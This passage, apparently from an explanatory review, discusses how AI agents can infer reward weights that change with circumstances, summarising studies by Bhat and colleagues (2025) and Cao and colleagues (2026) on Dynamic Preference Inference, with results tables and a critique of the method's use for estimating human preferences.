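At the start of the mission, *s* is 1, the rate is 9 and the health weight is 0.9. Halfway through, the rate is 3 and the weight is 0.75. When time has nearly run out, both priorities count equally. An observer would need to learn the starting rate of 9, and perhaps the final rate, but could use choices from the whole mission.

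The same behaviour could also arise if the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1 but each delay becomes more harmful as the deadline approaches. If the loss from waiting rises from 10 units to 90, a soldier with a constant health weight of 0.9 has the same threshold as a soldier with a weight of 0.5 and a loss of 10. Without an independent measure of the harm from delay, only the frequency of mistakes could distinguish these explanations. An agent that only recommends actions doesn't need to distinguish them, but one that moves to a mission without a deadline does, because the extra harm from delay should disappear with the deadline, whereas a lower concern for health might persist.

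Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, tested an agent whose reward weights depend on the situation. They ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks, to learn how people's weights vary. They then compared the agent with one that used a constant reward function.

The agent with varying weights achieved better trust and team performance, especially in missions that covered a wider range of situations. This may be because a soldier who stays healthy and on schedule might never reach a situation where the weights differ much. But Bhat and colleagues compared the agents in simulation and deliberately set the risk levels to bring out a difference between them. The result suggests that varying weights can matter, but it isn't evidence that they usually do. The researchers present the work as a starting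 point for an experiment with people.

Learning a weight that varies also takes more data. If an agent divides remaining health and remaining time into five levels each, it has 25 possible situations and may need a separate weight for each one. In one mission of 40 buildings, it would see only some of those situations. A simple formula like the one above needs far fewer numbers, but it will be wrong if people's priorities change in some other way.

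### Dynamic Preference Inference

*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method, Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), for an agent with several aims whose weights change with its circumstances. The agent infers weights for its own decisions rather than inferring a person's weights from their choices.

At each step, a neural network takes the last few states and outputs a normal distribution over unrestricted numbers, which a formula turns into weights that sum to 1. The agent draws several sets of weights from this distribution, keeps the set with the highest predicted weighted return, and chooses an action to suit those weights. Training adjusts the network and the agent's behaviour together.

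The tests used simulated environments in which the agent had to change its priorities to do well. In Queue, it could wait in line for food or cut ahead, and had to balance its energy against fairness. In Maze, it had to reach a goal before a deadline, avoid hazards and save energy as random events changed the conditions. Cao and colleagues ran 200 evaluation episodes for each of ten random seeds. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task.

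| | Queue | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| Fixed weights | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Weights set by rules for each event | 25.1% | 0.0% |
| DPI, trained with Q-learning | 29.1% | 42.9% |
| DPI, trained with PPO | 40.0% | 59.0% |

Q-learning and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) are two standard training algorithms. The agent with rules for each event used a form of Q-learning, so the Q-learning version of DPI is the fairer comparison. In Queue, that version's advantage is only 4 percentage points and the 95% intervals overlap, so much of the PPO version's gain there may come from PPO. In Maze, DPI's advantage is very large with either algorithm.

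The baselines raise the same concern as the agent fixed at 0.5. Random actions succeeded more often than fixed weights in Queue, and almost every alternative to DPI failed completely in Maze. The results are good evidence that DPI can cope with these environments, but weaker evidence of how it would compare with a well-chosen set of constant weights in an ordinary task.

Cao and colleagues also examined how the agent responded to events in the maze. It took shorter routes when the deadline moved closer, kept further from hazards when they spread, and waited or chose low-energy routes when energy was scarce. Removing any of three parts of the training objective made it recover more slowly.

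However, DPI's way of inferring weights would be unsuitable for estimating a person's preferences. It treats a set of weights as more plausible when the agent's estimated returns score well under it:

P(weights | recent history) ∝ prior × exp(β × weighted sum of returns)

Here β sets how strongly the returns affect the weights. Suppose a soldier's returns are −20 for health and −5 for time. The weighted sum is −18.5 with a health weight of 0.9 and −6.5 with a weight of 0.1, so the formula favours 0.1. An agent using this formula would conclude that a soldier with two injuries cares less about being injured again.

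This is partly intentional, because another training term discourages the agent from giving weight to aims it can't currently achieve, which may help it finish a maze. But a person can care a great deal about an aim that is going badly. To follow a person's changing weight, an agent should infer it from the person's choices, as in the example with the five candidate weights, and use the state of the mission only to predict when the weight might change.
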